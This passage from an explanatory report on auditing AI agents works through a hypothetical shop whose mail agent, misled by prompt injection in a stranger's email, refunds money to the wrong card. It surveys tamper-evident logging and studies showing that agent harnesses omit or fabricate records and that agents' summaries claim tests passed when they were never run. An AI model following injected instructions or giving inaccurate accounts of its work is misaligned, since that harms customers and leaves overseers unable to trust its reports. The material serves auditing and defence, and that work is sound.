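The paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten design principles that also cover consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Permissions should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. *AI Identity* similarly concluded in April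 that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents verify the path back to the original person.

Companies already sell parts of the solution. Auth0's Token Vault stores the tokens that give an agent access to services such as Google Drive, and logs each time the agent retrieves one. For sensitive actions, Auth0 can send an approval request to the user's phone and give the agent a token only if the user approves. Auth0 logs the request and whether the user approved it, refused it or let it expire.

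These entries would help the shop, but Auth0 acknowledges that the vault does not fully close the audit gap. Because the agent still calls the outside service with access granted by the user, that service's log may attribute the action to her. An investigator would also need Auth0's log to know that an agent was involved.

### Permission, execution and cause

A log line such as "staff-12 refunded $240 through the mail agent" does not distinguish between who had permission, who executed the payment, and what caused it. These can differ even when every field in the entry is accurate.

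The table below gives four possible explanations for a $240 refund to the new card. The clerk started the run in each of them.

| What happened | Who had permission | Who executed it | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for a refund to her new card | Mail agent, acting for staff-12 | Mail agent, run 7714 | The customer's request |
| A stranger wrote in her name | Mail agent, acting for staff-12 | Mail agent, run 7714 | The stranger's text |
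| The clerk told the agent to pay a friend's card | Mail agent, acting for staff-12 | Mail agent, run 7714 | The clerk's instruction |
| The payment company's reply got lost, and the harness sent the refund again | Mail agent, acting for staff-12 | The harness, without a new call from the model | The vendor's retry code |

The payment company could receive the same token in all four cases. The permission is valid each time, and nothing in the token distinguishes the customer from the stranger. Nian and colleagues write that research on delegation in general covers who may act, but that tracing who caused an outcome through a chain of agents remains largely unsolved.

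South and colleagues expect verifiable delegation to reduce the risk of attributing actions to the wrong party. That seems right when an outsider pretends to be the shop's agent, because the outsider would have no valid token. But an agent misled by prompt injection does have a valid token. Better tokens could then leave the clerk worse off than the shared account did, because they link her specifically to a payment she never wanted.

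To establish the cause, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read. If the card number appears in an instruction from the clerk, her claim that a stranger tricked the agent looks much weaker. Automated search for the faulty step can help in longer runs, but it also depends on this record.

The payments may have no single cause. The stranger wrote the email, the model followed it, and the shop's rule allowed refunds to unknown cards. If any one of these had been missing, the payments would probably not have happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore suggests assigning operational accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. The shop could decide, for example, that the manager who sets the refund rules answers internally for payments that comply with them. This would settle who has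 to deal with the problem, but it would not identify the person who wrote the email.

Tokens can still limit the damage. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its permission for something that person isn't allowed to do. The shop cannot rely on the model to detect every trick, but the code that checks the token doesn't use the email's text. If the permission covers only refunds to cards on file, the stranger's text may still cause the agent to attempt a refund to another card, but the code will reject it.

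### Identifiers and privacy

The main objection to persistent identifiers is that they make people easier to follow. If an agent books someone's travel, orders her medicine and answers her mail, a record of its activity is close to a record of her life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies that run agents could use such records for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. South and colleagues raise the same concern about their own design, in which the company that handles logins could track a user's agents across many services.

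A company can give each service a different pseudonym for the same user, called a pairwise pseudonym. The payment company might know a customer as 3382 and the carrier might know her as 9015, so they could not match their records by identifier alone. The company that issues the pseudonyms still knows that both belong to her.

Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that its holder can present without contacting a central login company each time. It can support selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal only the facts a service needs. For example, an agent could prove that it may issue refunds for the shop without revealing which clerk started it. South and colleagues consider this better for privacy, but note that developers would have to rebuild functions that login systems already provide, such as revocation.

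RFC 8693 also permits pseudonymous or anonymous users in tokens, and the sample token uses "staff-12" instead of the clerk's name. The payment company can tell the shop which clerk to ask about without learning who she is. But if the shop deletes the list that connects numbers to names, nobody can trace the payment to her, and if it reuses her number for a new employee, an investigator may trace the payment to the wrong person.

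Using pseudonyms can conflict with linking logs across companies. If the shop attached the same permanent customer number to every call, the payment company and the carrier could still match their records on that customer. A fresh identifier for each run reduces the problem, because the two companies could use it to connect their entries for one refund, but not to connect that refund with the customer's order six months later.

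Access to the records can also depend on why someone needs them. Chan and colleagues distinguish between aggregated, de-identified and identifiable information, and suggest that an independent third party could approve requests to identify a particular user. A researcher studying how often agents split refunds needs only totals. Someone investigating the $480 refund could start with pseudonymized records of run 7714, and ask for the clerk's name only if those records pointed to her instructions.

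## Showing that a record has not been changed

The shop has kept the harness's log since the day of the refunds. It might prefer a log without the blocked $480 attempt, because that entry shows that the shop's own rule had already stopped this refund once. The customer cannot tell from the log alone whether someone has removed or altered an entry. Hashes and signatures can let her check, but how much the check proves depends on who holds the keys and whether anyone outside the shop kept an earlier hash.

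### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary database table.
- Level 1, append-only: the storage accepts new entries, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry's hash depends on the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the links after it.
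- Level 3, signed: entries or batches of entries carry digital signatures, so an outsider can check them without relying on the system that wrote them.

Of the existing approaches the researchers surveyed, only two offered any cryptographic protection or way of detecting changes.

A higher level does not always include the protection of the lower ones. Append-only storage can prevent deletion, while hashes and signatures only help someone detect it. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes hardware such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. If the shop signed each entry separately, it could delete the entry for the blocked attempt and the remaining signatures would still be valid. Signatures therefore need a chain, or something else that fixes the number and order of the entries.

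### A hash chain on three entries

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry depends on everything before it. If e(i) is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. For the three refund calls, the chain could look like this. The hashes are invented and have only four characters, whereas those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

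| i | Entry e(i) | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call c-03: $480 to card ending 9031, blocked | 7be2 |
| 2 | Call c-04: $240 to card ending 9031, paid | 19d4 |
| 3 | Call c-05: $240 to card ending 9031, paid | c05a |

Suppose someone at the shop edits entry 2 so that the money appears to have gone to the card on file. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start gets 7be2 for entry 1, as expected, but 84f1 instead of 19d4 for entry 2. If the editor also replaced the stored 19d4 with 84f1, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the value stored there, c05a, was computed from 19d4.

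Now suppose the editor leaves entry 2 alone and deletes entry 3 with its hash. The two remaining entries pass every check, and the log shows one refund instead of two. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that work across organisations, reports this gap in its own chained and signed log. The log's checks caught every deliberate change to an entry's agent, model, time, tool or arguments, but they could not detect deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

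The editor can also recompute the whole chain. The hash function is public and the formula contains no secret, so he can delete the blocked attempt and calculate new hashes for the two refunds, which produces a valid chain. A longer log would not slow him down much. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a control layer for tool calls inside an operating system, reports that writing one chained record takes 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, he could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a second.

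Only someone who had kept the original c05a could tell that the chain was new. With a hash chain, the shop therefore has to protect only one short value instead of the whole log. It can do this by adding a secret that an intruder cannot recover, giving the value to someone else, or both.

### Keys that the harness erases

A message authentication code, or tag, is a short value computed from data and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for altered data. But if the harness used the same key all year, an intruder who took over its machine would find the key there and could alter old entries and make valid tags for them.

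Bellare and Yee proposed in 1997 that the key should keep changing and that the machine should erase each old one. They called the resulting protection of earlier entries forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey used the same idea in a complete logging scheme, which they also published in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). For the refund log, it would work roughly as follows:

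1. Before the run, the harness shares a starting key, A(1), with a trusted machine outside the shop, such as its auditor's.
2. The harness writes the blocked attempt, computes h(1), and uses A(1) to make a tag for h(1).
3. It computes the next key, A(2) = H(A(1)), and erases A(1).
4. It does the same for each refund, and after the third entry it holds only A(4).

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine at 10:50. To alter the first refund, he needs A(2), which he could get from A(4) only by reversing the hash function. The auditor can compute every key from A(1) and check every tag. The intruder can still delete the second refund from the end of the log, but he cannot write a valid entry in its place because A(3) is no longer on the machine. The log the auditor receives would then end without the closing entry that Schneier and Kelsey require.

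Everything the intruder writes after 10:50 will look valid, and no cryptography can change that. Schneier and Kelsey also acknowledge that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each entry there immediately. A harness that uses a hosted model needs a working connection anyway, so copying each entry to another company's server may be the simplest protection for the shop.

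Erasing keys protects the shop from an intruder better than it protects the customer from the shop, which could have kept a copy of A(1) and used it to rewrite every entry and tag. The auditor could also forge entries, since checking a tag requires the same key as making one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addressed the auditor's ability to forge entries by using public-key cryptography, which lets someone verify a log without being able to write to it.

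### Speed under heavy load

An intruder may also tamper with an entry before the logging software has protected it, because many systems queue entries and process them a moment later. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume an attacker who breaks into a server, gains full control and tries to remove the evidence. Their system, Nitro, runs inside the core of the Linux operating system and makes the tag as soon as the event occurs. It then replaces the key, so an attacker who later gains control can't find the old one.

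Nitro keeps one running tag that covers all entries so far and overwrites it with each new entry. To pass off a shortened log as complete, an attacker would need an earlier running tag. Nitro saves some earlier tags, but it encrypts them. If someone has altered the log, an auditor can use these saved tags to find how much of the beginning is intact.

The researchers compared Nitro with QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, in seven stress tests. QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of entries because it could not keep up, while Nitro never lost more than 2.2%. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in more realistic tests. The cryptography alone does not explain the difference, since adding Nitro's tags to eAudit, a fast logger without such protection, increased eAudit's data loss about 35-fold. The researchers had to design the logging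 and the cryptography together, for example by shrinking entries to an average of 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 in Linux's standard audit log.

These systems record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, which are far more frequent than an agent's tool calls. The shop's mail agent would never produce that many entries, but an agent that runs shell commands might if its operator also wants to record what each command did to the machine. Entries lost before the system tags them leave no broken link, so a log with large gaps can still pass verification.

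### Trees and short proofs

To check one entry in a chain, the customer needs every later entry up to a hash she trusts. So the shop would have to show her other customers' refunds, and in a log of a million entries, she could need nearly all the entries.

Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 how to avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. Suppose the refund log has a fourth entry that marks the end of the run. The harness hashes each entry separately to get a(1) to a(4). It then hashes a(1) with a(2), hashes a(3) with a(4), and hashes the two results together to get the root, which depends on all four entries.

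To prove that the first refund is in the log, the shop gives the customer that entry, the hash a(1), and the combined hash of a(3) and a(4). She hashes the entry to get a(2), combines it with a(1), and combines the result with the other hash. If the final hash matches the root, the entry was in the log that produced that root, and she has confirmed this without seeing any other entry.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a million entries need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The log's keeper can also prove, with a similarly short list of hashes, that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

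Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest, which fits a dispute between a customer and a shop. Their design works only if other people keep earlier roots and compare them. If the shop holds the only copy of the roots, it can rebuild the tree as easily as it could rebuild a chain.

### Leaving a hash with someone else

Depositing the latest hash or root with an outside party is called anchoring. The outside party learns nothing useful about the entries, but if the organization keeping the log later rewrites any entry the deposited value covers, the recomputed value will no longer match it.

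The payment company could serve this purpose with almost no extra work. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest chain values in their own logs. If the shop's harness attached its latest hash to every refund request, the request for the first $240 would include 7be2, the hash of the blocked $480 attempt. The payment company would hold proof of that attempt even though it never received the $480 request. If the shop later deleted the attempt, its log would no longer produce 7be2. The request for the second $240 would include 19d4, but the payment company would not receive c05a until the next request.

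Specialised services can also help show that a record has not been changed. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time. A public log, also called a transparency log, publishes every hash it receives in a tree that anyone can inspect. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, so no single company can easily rewrite it.

### Agent Flight Recorder

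*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that combines a chain, a tree and a blockchain. Each record contains much of the same information as the sample refund record, but has separate fields for the call the model proposed and the command that ran. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between model versions and because providers may forbid logging it.

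The recorder first converts each record to a standard sequence of bytes. Otherwise, one program might write an amount as 240 and another as 240.0, and the hashes would differ even though nobody had changed the record. The recorder then adds the record to a hash chain and, after every 100 records, builds a hash tree from that batch. If M(t) is the root of the tree for batch t, the recorder publishes R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)) on the blockchain, where H is a hash function. Because each published value includes the previous one, an auditor can detect a missing batch. The records themselves stay off the blockchain, in encrypted storage.

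In tests with 10,000 simulated events, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. It used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. About one event in 100 took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. An operator could do that work in the background.

The researchers also tampered with the log at ten positions and checked whether the verifier noticed:

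| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain failed to detect changes at one of the ten positions, the end of the log. The tree detected them there only because the simulated attacker did not alter the stored hashes. An attacker who recomputed the chain and tree after each change would have escaped detection in the first two configurations. The researchers acknowledge that their detection rates depend on what evidence has survived, and that an auditor needs a copy from another machine to detect entries cut off after a break-in. The last column is the relevant one for the shop.

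### What the 8.3 milliseconds include

Aegis signs each record with a key belonging to the agent and links the records in a hash chain, which puts it at level 3. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 ms on a local installation, and the delay was no more than 23.1 ms for 99% of calls.

The steps they list as part of this time are extracting text from the arguments, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying the call, and applying the policies. They do not list signing or storing the record, so the figure is best read as the time it takes to check a call before it runs. Protecting the record seems to take much less time, judging by the microseconds measured for Agent Flight Recorder and *Governed MCP*. Even in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, where verifying signatures accounts for most of the time, all the checks on a request with one tool call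 took about 174 microseconds.

Aegis also guards against a different opponent. Yuan and colleagues distrust the model, which may follow injected instructions, but they trust the code that intercepts calls and the service that checks them. If the shop runs both and holds the signing keys, it can sign a rewritten log. The designs make quite different assumptions about this:

| Design | What the attacker may do | What the attacker must not reach |
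|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Edit entries | The latest hash |
| Schneier and Kelsey | Take over the logging machine | Erased keys, and the starting key on the trusted machine |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gain full control of a server | Overwritten keys, and the auditor's starting secret |
| Crosby and Wallach | Run the log dishonestly | Roots that other people keep |
| Yuan and colleagues | Make the model request harmful calls | The interception code, the checking service and the signing keys |
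| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Take over the agent's machine and alter or fork its log | Roots already on the blockchain |

In the refund dispute, the customer's main worry is that the operator has changed the record. A design that relies entirely on keys the operator holds gives her little protection, however strong the cryptography.

### Keys, delays and deletion

Managing the keys is probably a bigger problem than computing time. The harness needs its signing key at all times, and anyone who copies the key can sign invented entries. The shop also has to keep the matching public keys for as long as someone may need to check old entries. A backup of the machine may contain a key that the harness has since erased. Every later key can be computed from that one, so someone with the backup could rewrite everything logged after the backup was made.

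Anchoring less often saves money but leaves recent entries exposed for longer. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fees for 100 transactions on a test network and projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum |
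|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Fees fluctuate, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. A small shop would also fill its batches more slowly. With 1,000 events a day, a batch of 100 would take almost two and a half hours, which is plenty of time to delete the record of a blocked refund. The shop should anchor at fixed times, whether or not a batch is full. Someone outside the shop should check that it does, because a dishonest operator could delay anchoring.

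A chain also conflicts with any duty to delete personal data, since removing an entry breaks the links after it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by keeping the encrypted contents outside the chain and destroying the keys when the contents must be deleted, though they do not claim that this satisfies the law.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only one of these options that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree on beforehand. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Where two companies have already agreed on an auditor, they accept that a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler, though they did not test either alternative. Only the blockchain version in their experiments allowed neutral verification, but it was also the only version that deposited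 a hash externally.

The blockchain's advantage over a signed timestamp seems smaller than suggested. To check the shop's record, the customer has to know which blockchain account belongs to the shop, so the shop must have published that in advance. She also needs the entry and its proof, which the blockchain does not store. And a timestamp could convince her even if she hadn't agreed to it beforehand, as long as the signing authority is independent of the shop.

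A timestamp doesn't stop the shop from preparing two logs, one with the blocked attempt and one without, getting genuine timestamps for both, and later producing whichever suits it. With a public log or a blockchain, anyone could find both hashes, provided the shop had committed to a single account.

For the shop, an established public log would probably do everything a blockchain could. A blockchain makes more sense for two companies that have no operator they both trust, or that need the evidence to outlast whoever runs the log.

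### What a valid seal proves

Suppose the shop hands over its log with a hash chain and a signature, and a public log shows that it received the chain's latest hash at 10:45. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, an auditor can conclude that these exact entries existed in this order by 10:45, and that someone with the shop's key signed them. This assumes that nobody has broken the hash function or stolen the key, and that the public log's operator is honest about the time.

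She cannot tell whether the shop changed the log before sealing it at 10:45. The first refund went out at 10:42:07, so the shop had almost three minutes to alter that refund's entry. If the shop had sealed the log three months later, after the customer complained, the seal would be just as valid, but she could not tell whether the log had changed during those three months. Nian and colleagues make the same point about records signed late.

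The times inside the entries come from the harness's own clock, so they need outside evidence. The payment company's reference number helps, because the shop could not have known it before the company accepted the refund. The entry containing that number must therefore have been written after that and by 10:45. The entry could still have been false when the harness wrote it, and the seal would still verify.

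## Whether an unchanged record is true and complete

A seal protects only what the harness wrote down. If the shop's harness never logged the blocked $480 attempt, the log's hash chain will be intact and its signature valid, even though its most important entry is missing.

Dai and colleagues distinguish three ways a record can be wrong. An omission leaves out something that happened, a rewrite changes it, and a fabrication adds something that never happened. In the shop's log, an omission could leave out the $480 attempt, a rewrite could replace the stranger's card number with the one on file, and a fabrication could add a lookup that never ran. A harness can introduce any of these errors without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, for example, makes omissions when it drops the replies it has rejected.

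To test whether a seal would help, the researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for programming tasks, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a false claim that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This is unsurprising, but it shows that a sealed log is not by itself proof of what an agent did.

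The researchers call a record backed only by its own writer "hearsay", after the courtroom rule. They tested whether a careful reader, or a separate account kept by someone else, could reveal a problem if the harness's seal cannot show that such a record is true.

### What existing harnesses keep

The researchers first looked for records that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. They audited sixteen open-source frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none. Three of the frameworks kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself and, in one case, also computed its checksum.

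A language model performed the audit and had to cite a file and line number for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the audit but not this one. Thirteen of the frameworks came from a survey of coding agents, and the researchers had to exclude closed-source products, so the audit provides little evidence about commercial customer-service software like the shop's.

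Records also lose content when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, using GPT-5.5 as its model, saved records with some tool calls missing on 19 of 28 runs. Of the 412 calls the model sent, 37 were missing. SWE-agent had discarded 21 of these because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because the model added an argument SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

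A check of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, so the overall rate is not an estimate for harnesses in general.

### What a reader can tell from the record

The researchers built a benchmark, also called Hearsay, from fourteen programming tasks. Eight use synthetic data to reproduce faults from real incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from open-source projects. The researchers ran each task twice on each of five harnesses with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. They repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the runs on three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

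Three models then examined the records of the first 140 runs. Each model also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code, two files that the harness had not written. The models had to name the fault the agent had been working on and quote the passages that supported their answer. A program labelled each quotation according to who had written it.

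In a separate test, the researchers altered one entry in copies of 115 records. They showed the examiners the altered copies and the originals, one at a time, and asked whether each had been altered. Human volunteers did parts of the same work, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations actually corroborated | Altered copies noticed | Unaltered originals flagged |
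|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records helped examiners find what had gone wrong. When given only the final code, no examiner named the fault in more than 17% of runs.

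But the examiners overstated the share of their quotations that were corroborated by 18 to 55 percentage points. The standard was generous, since a quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, even tool output that the harness had copied into its log. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two files written outside the harness, and 4% to 15% did not appear in the material at all.

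Someone investigating the refund could easily make the same mistake if the log contains a lookup result showing that the card ending 9031 is on file, followed by the model's statement that it has checked the card. The statement isn't independent evidence, because the model had only the result that the harness gave it. If the harness reported the lookup wrongly, both entries are wrong.

The examiners were also poor at detecting alterations. Gemini detected the most, but mainly because it flagged so many records. If one record in ten were altered, fewer than one in five of the records Gemini flagged would be altered ones. About half of those Sonnet flagged would be, but Sonnet would miss half of the altered records. These rates are for careful alterations. The researchers had refined their method over five rounds, until Sonnet could no longer reliably tell the altered copy from the original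 when given both.

Omissions are especially hard to detect because the remaining entries read normally. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet flagged as unfaithful 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The invented claim about passing tests was easier to notice. Sonnet flagged it in all 14 records when asked whether the records were faithful. But when asked only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the claim every time as the agent's own report. An investigator who uses a model to summarise a log should therefore ask separately whether anything in the log lacks support.

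Also giving the examiners an independent log of the run made little difference. On the first 140 runs, it changed how often they named the fault by at most about two percentage points, and most of what they quoted from the log was the agent's own words. The researchers wrote a program to compare the two accounts for alterations, and did not ask the examiners to do this.

### Keeping a second account

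Dai and colleagues propose a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. A harness can put anything in its log, but to get any work done it has to call the model and act on the computer it runs on, so the second writer records the run at those two points.

A proxy relays traffic between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. Another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes in the environment. Both write to a ledger that the harness cannot edit. A third program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, which exposes any later changes to that record.

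The comparison runs in both directions. If the ledger contains a message that the harness's record lacks, the harness omitted it. If the record contains a message that the ledger lacks, the harness fabricated or rewrote it. For the shop, the comparison might look like this, supposing the harness had got three things wrong:

| Message | Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's call to refund $480 | Present | Absent | Omission |
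| Model's call to refund the first $240 | Card ending 9031 | Card on file | Rewrite |
| Lookup result confirming the new card | Absent | Present | Fabrication |

The ledger covers only what passes through those two points. If a manager approves refunds in a separate program that reports only to the harness, the ledger may not record her approval. The shop would need a copy of the approval from that program.

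The main part of the code is about 230 lines, and each log format needs another 15 to 26 lines to split it into messages. Most formats also need a few exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger as the researchers stored it took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although a more compact version would take only 1.08 times as much.

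### How well the comparison works

The researchers tested the method on records that they had altered themselves, reading one record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Records | Alterations detected | Unaltered records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two other harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

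The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs makes the program look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115. Most of these alarms had the same harmless cause: the harness had logged a final tool result that it never sent back to the model.

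The 84 records from GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The program also reported missing messages in 15 of those records, but SWE-agent had omitted those messages, so the reports were not false alarms. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as about 3.6%. The true bound is probably higher, because the runs repeat the same fourteen tasks and are not independent.

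A program that never flagged anything would also raise no false alarms on unaltered records. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged every one.

They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add fabrications that the program would miss. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the program checked only whether a sentence had ever passed between the harness and the model. This gap would matter for payments, because a harness could copy a genuine "refund accepted" result into its log a second time and so record an extra refund that never took place.

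After the first round, the researchers closed the gap by allowing each message in the ledger to account for only one entry in the record, except for tool results that a harness legitimately stores twice. The revised program caught all 50 fabrications in the second round, but it raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, cline, where the original program had raised none.

### What the ledger misses, and who controls it

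If a harness gives the model the same false information that it logs, the model side of the ledger contains that information too. The researchers built a harness that changed a failing test's output to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The environment side still recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the false output in all 11 runs where the harness altered it, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

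Both sides can miss other changes. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only an exit code to compare it with. The program also doesn't check the prompts the harness writes, because nobody outside the harness can confirm what they should contain. In the refund case, a harness could alter the customer's email before passing it to the model, and the ledger would record the altered version, though the company that hosts the shop's mailbox would have the original.

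The most serious limit in a dispute is that someone has to run the ledger. In the experiments, the researchers acted as an honest operator. If the shop runs both the harness and the ledger, it can rewrite both so that they agree. The shop could then use the method to find out whether the vendor's harness was faulty, but the customer would have little reason to trust the shop.

The model provider's own copies can help check the record. The researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they tested later, though, OpenAI returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. They also retrieved the first set within 24 hours, which doesn't show whether the copies would still be available if the shop's customer complained three months later.

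The model provider's copy is independent of the shop, but the provider may not be neutral. If the vendor argues that the model caused the loss, the provider has an interest in what its records contain. Two copies held by parties with opposing interests are still better than one, because the parties would have to collude to make a false record match.

The experiments used short programming tasks, five harnesses and one operator. A shop's agent works with payments and customer records on other companies' computers. The shop cannot watch processes start or files change there, so the other company has to write the second record of the agent's actions.

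### The payment company as second writer

The payment company already keeps a log of every refund request it receives, and neither the shop nor its vendor can edit that log. If the harness's record listed the card on file as the destination of the two $240 refunds, the log would show that the money went to the card ending 9031. If the harness had returned an error to the model for the first refund, the log would show that the refund had succeeded.

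The log can also provide information that is often missing from the conversation between the model and the harness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a transcript in which the same payment instruction appears twice. Usually nobody can tell from the transcript whether the payment service carried out the instruction twice or the harness recorded one payment twice, but the payment company would know.

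The payment company has no record of the blocked $480 attempt, but the model provider does. Together, the two outside companies' records could confirm the whole sequence without the harness's log: a call for $480, a refusal as reported to the model, and two payments of $240. An investigator would have to persuade both companies to hand them over.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes making such evidence routine by having each service that receives a call from an agent sign a receipt with its own key. The receipt would contain the type of action, whether the service carried it out, the time, and hashes of the request and the result. The service would encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Even someone who controlled the harness could not forge a receipt without the service's key. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds,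 excluding the time to send it to a public log.

The proposal has several weaknesses, most of which Figuera acknowledges:

- A call that never reaches a service produces no receipt, so the $480 attempt would again be missing.
- A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. Receipts from other services involved in the same action would make this harder. For a refund, the bank that issued the card could be one.
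- The public log's operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others.
- Services have little reason to issue receipts, and as of May 2026 none did.

Receipts would also help the shop more than the customer. As the agent's owner, the shop could use them against its vendor, but the customer could not decrypt them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a similar problem in several agent systems, which produce detailed technical traces but no equivalent record for the person whose account or transaction changed. The shop could partly fix this by emailing the amount and the last four digits of the card to the address it already had on file. If a stranger had written the original request, the customer would probably have found out that morning.

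### What the agent's own report is worth

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did. The shop's staff may read only that summary, so a false one could become the shop's official account of the refund.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' summaries of their work with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used the agents on their own projects. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave some actions out, since a typical session had 59. But some summaries also claimed results that the log did not support. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command.

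The summaries also tended to drift towards the agent's original plan. They gave the correct sequence of actions when the agent had followed its plan, but resembled the plan more than the actions as the agent departed further from it. If the shop's agent had planned to refund the card on file and then refunded a different one, its summary might therefore describe the intended refund. The researchers do not claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone, and their data could not show why the summaries drifted.

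The researchers tried to measure how many claims were unsupported by asking a model to check each one against the log. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure. The model erred in the same direction as the examiners in the Hearsay tests, who also overrated the evidence. The researchers also treated the harness's log as the truth, so they would count a true claim as unsupported if the harness had failed to log the action.

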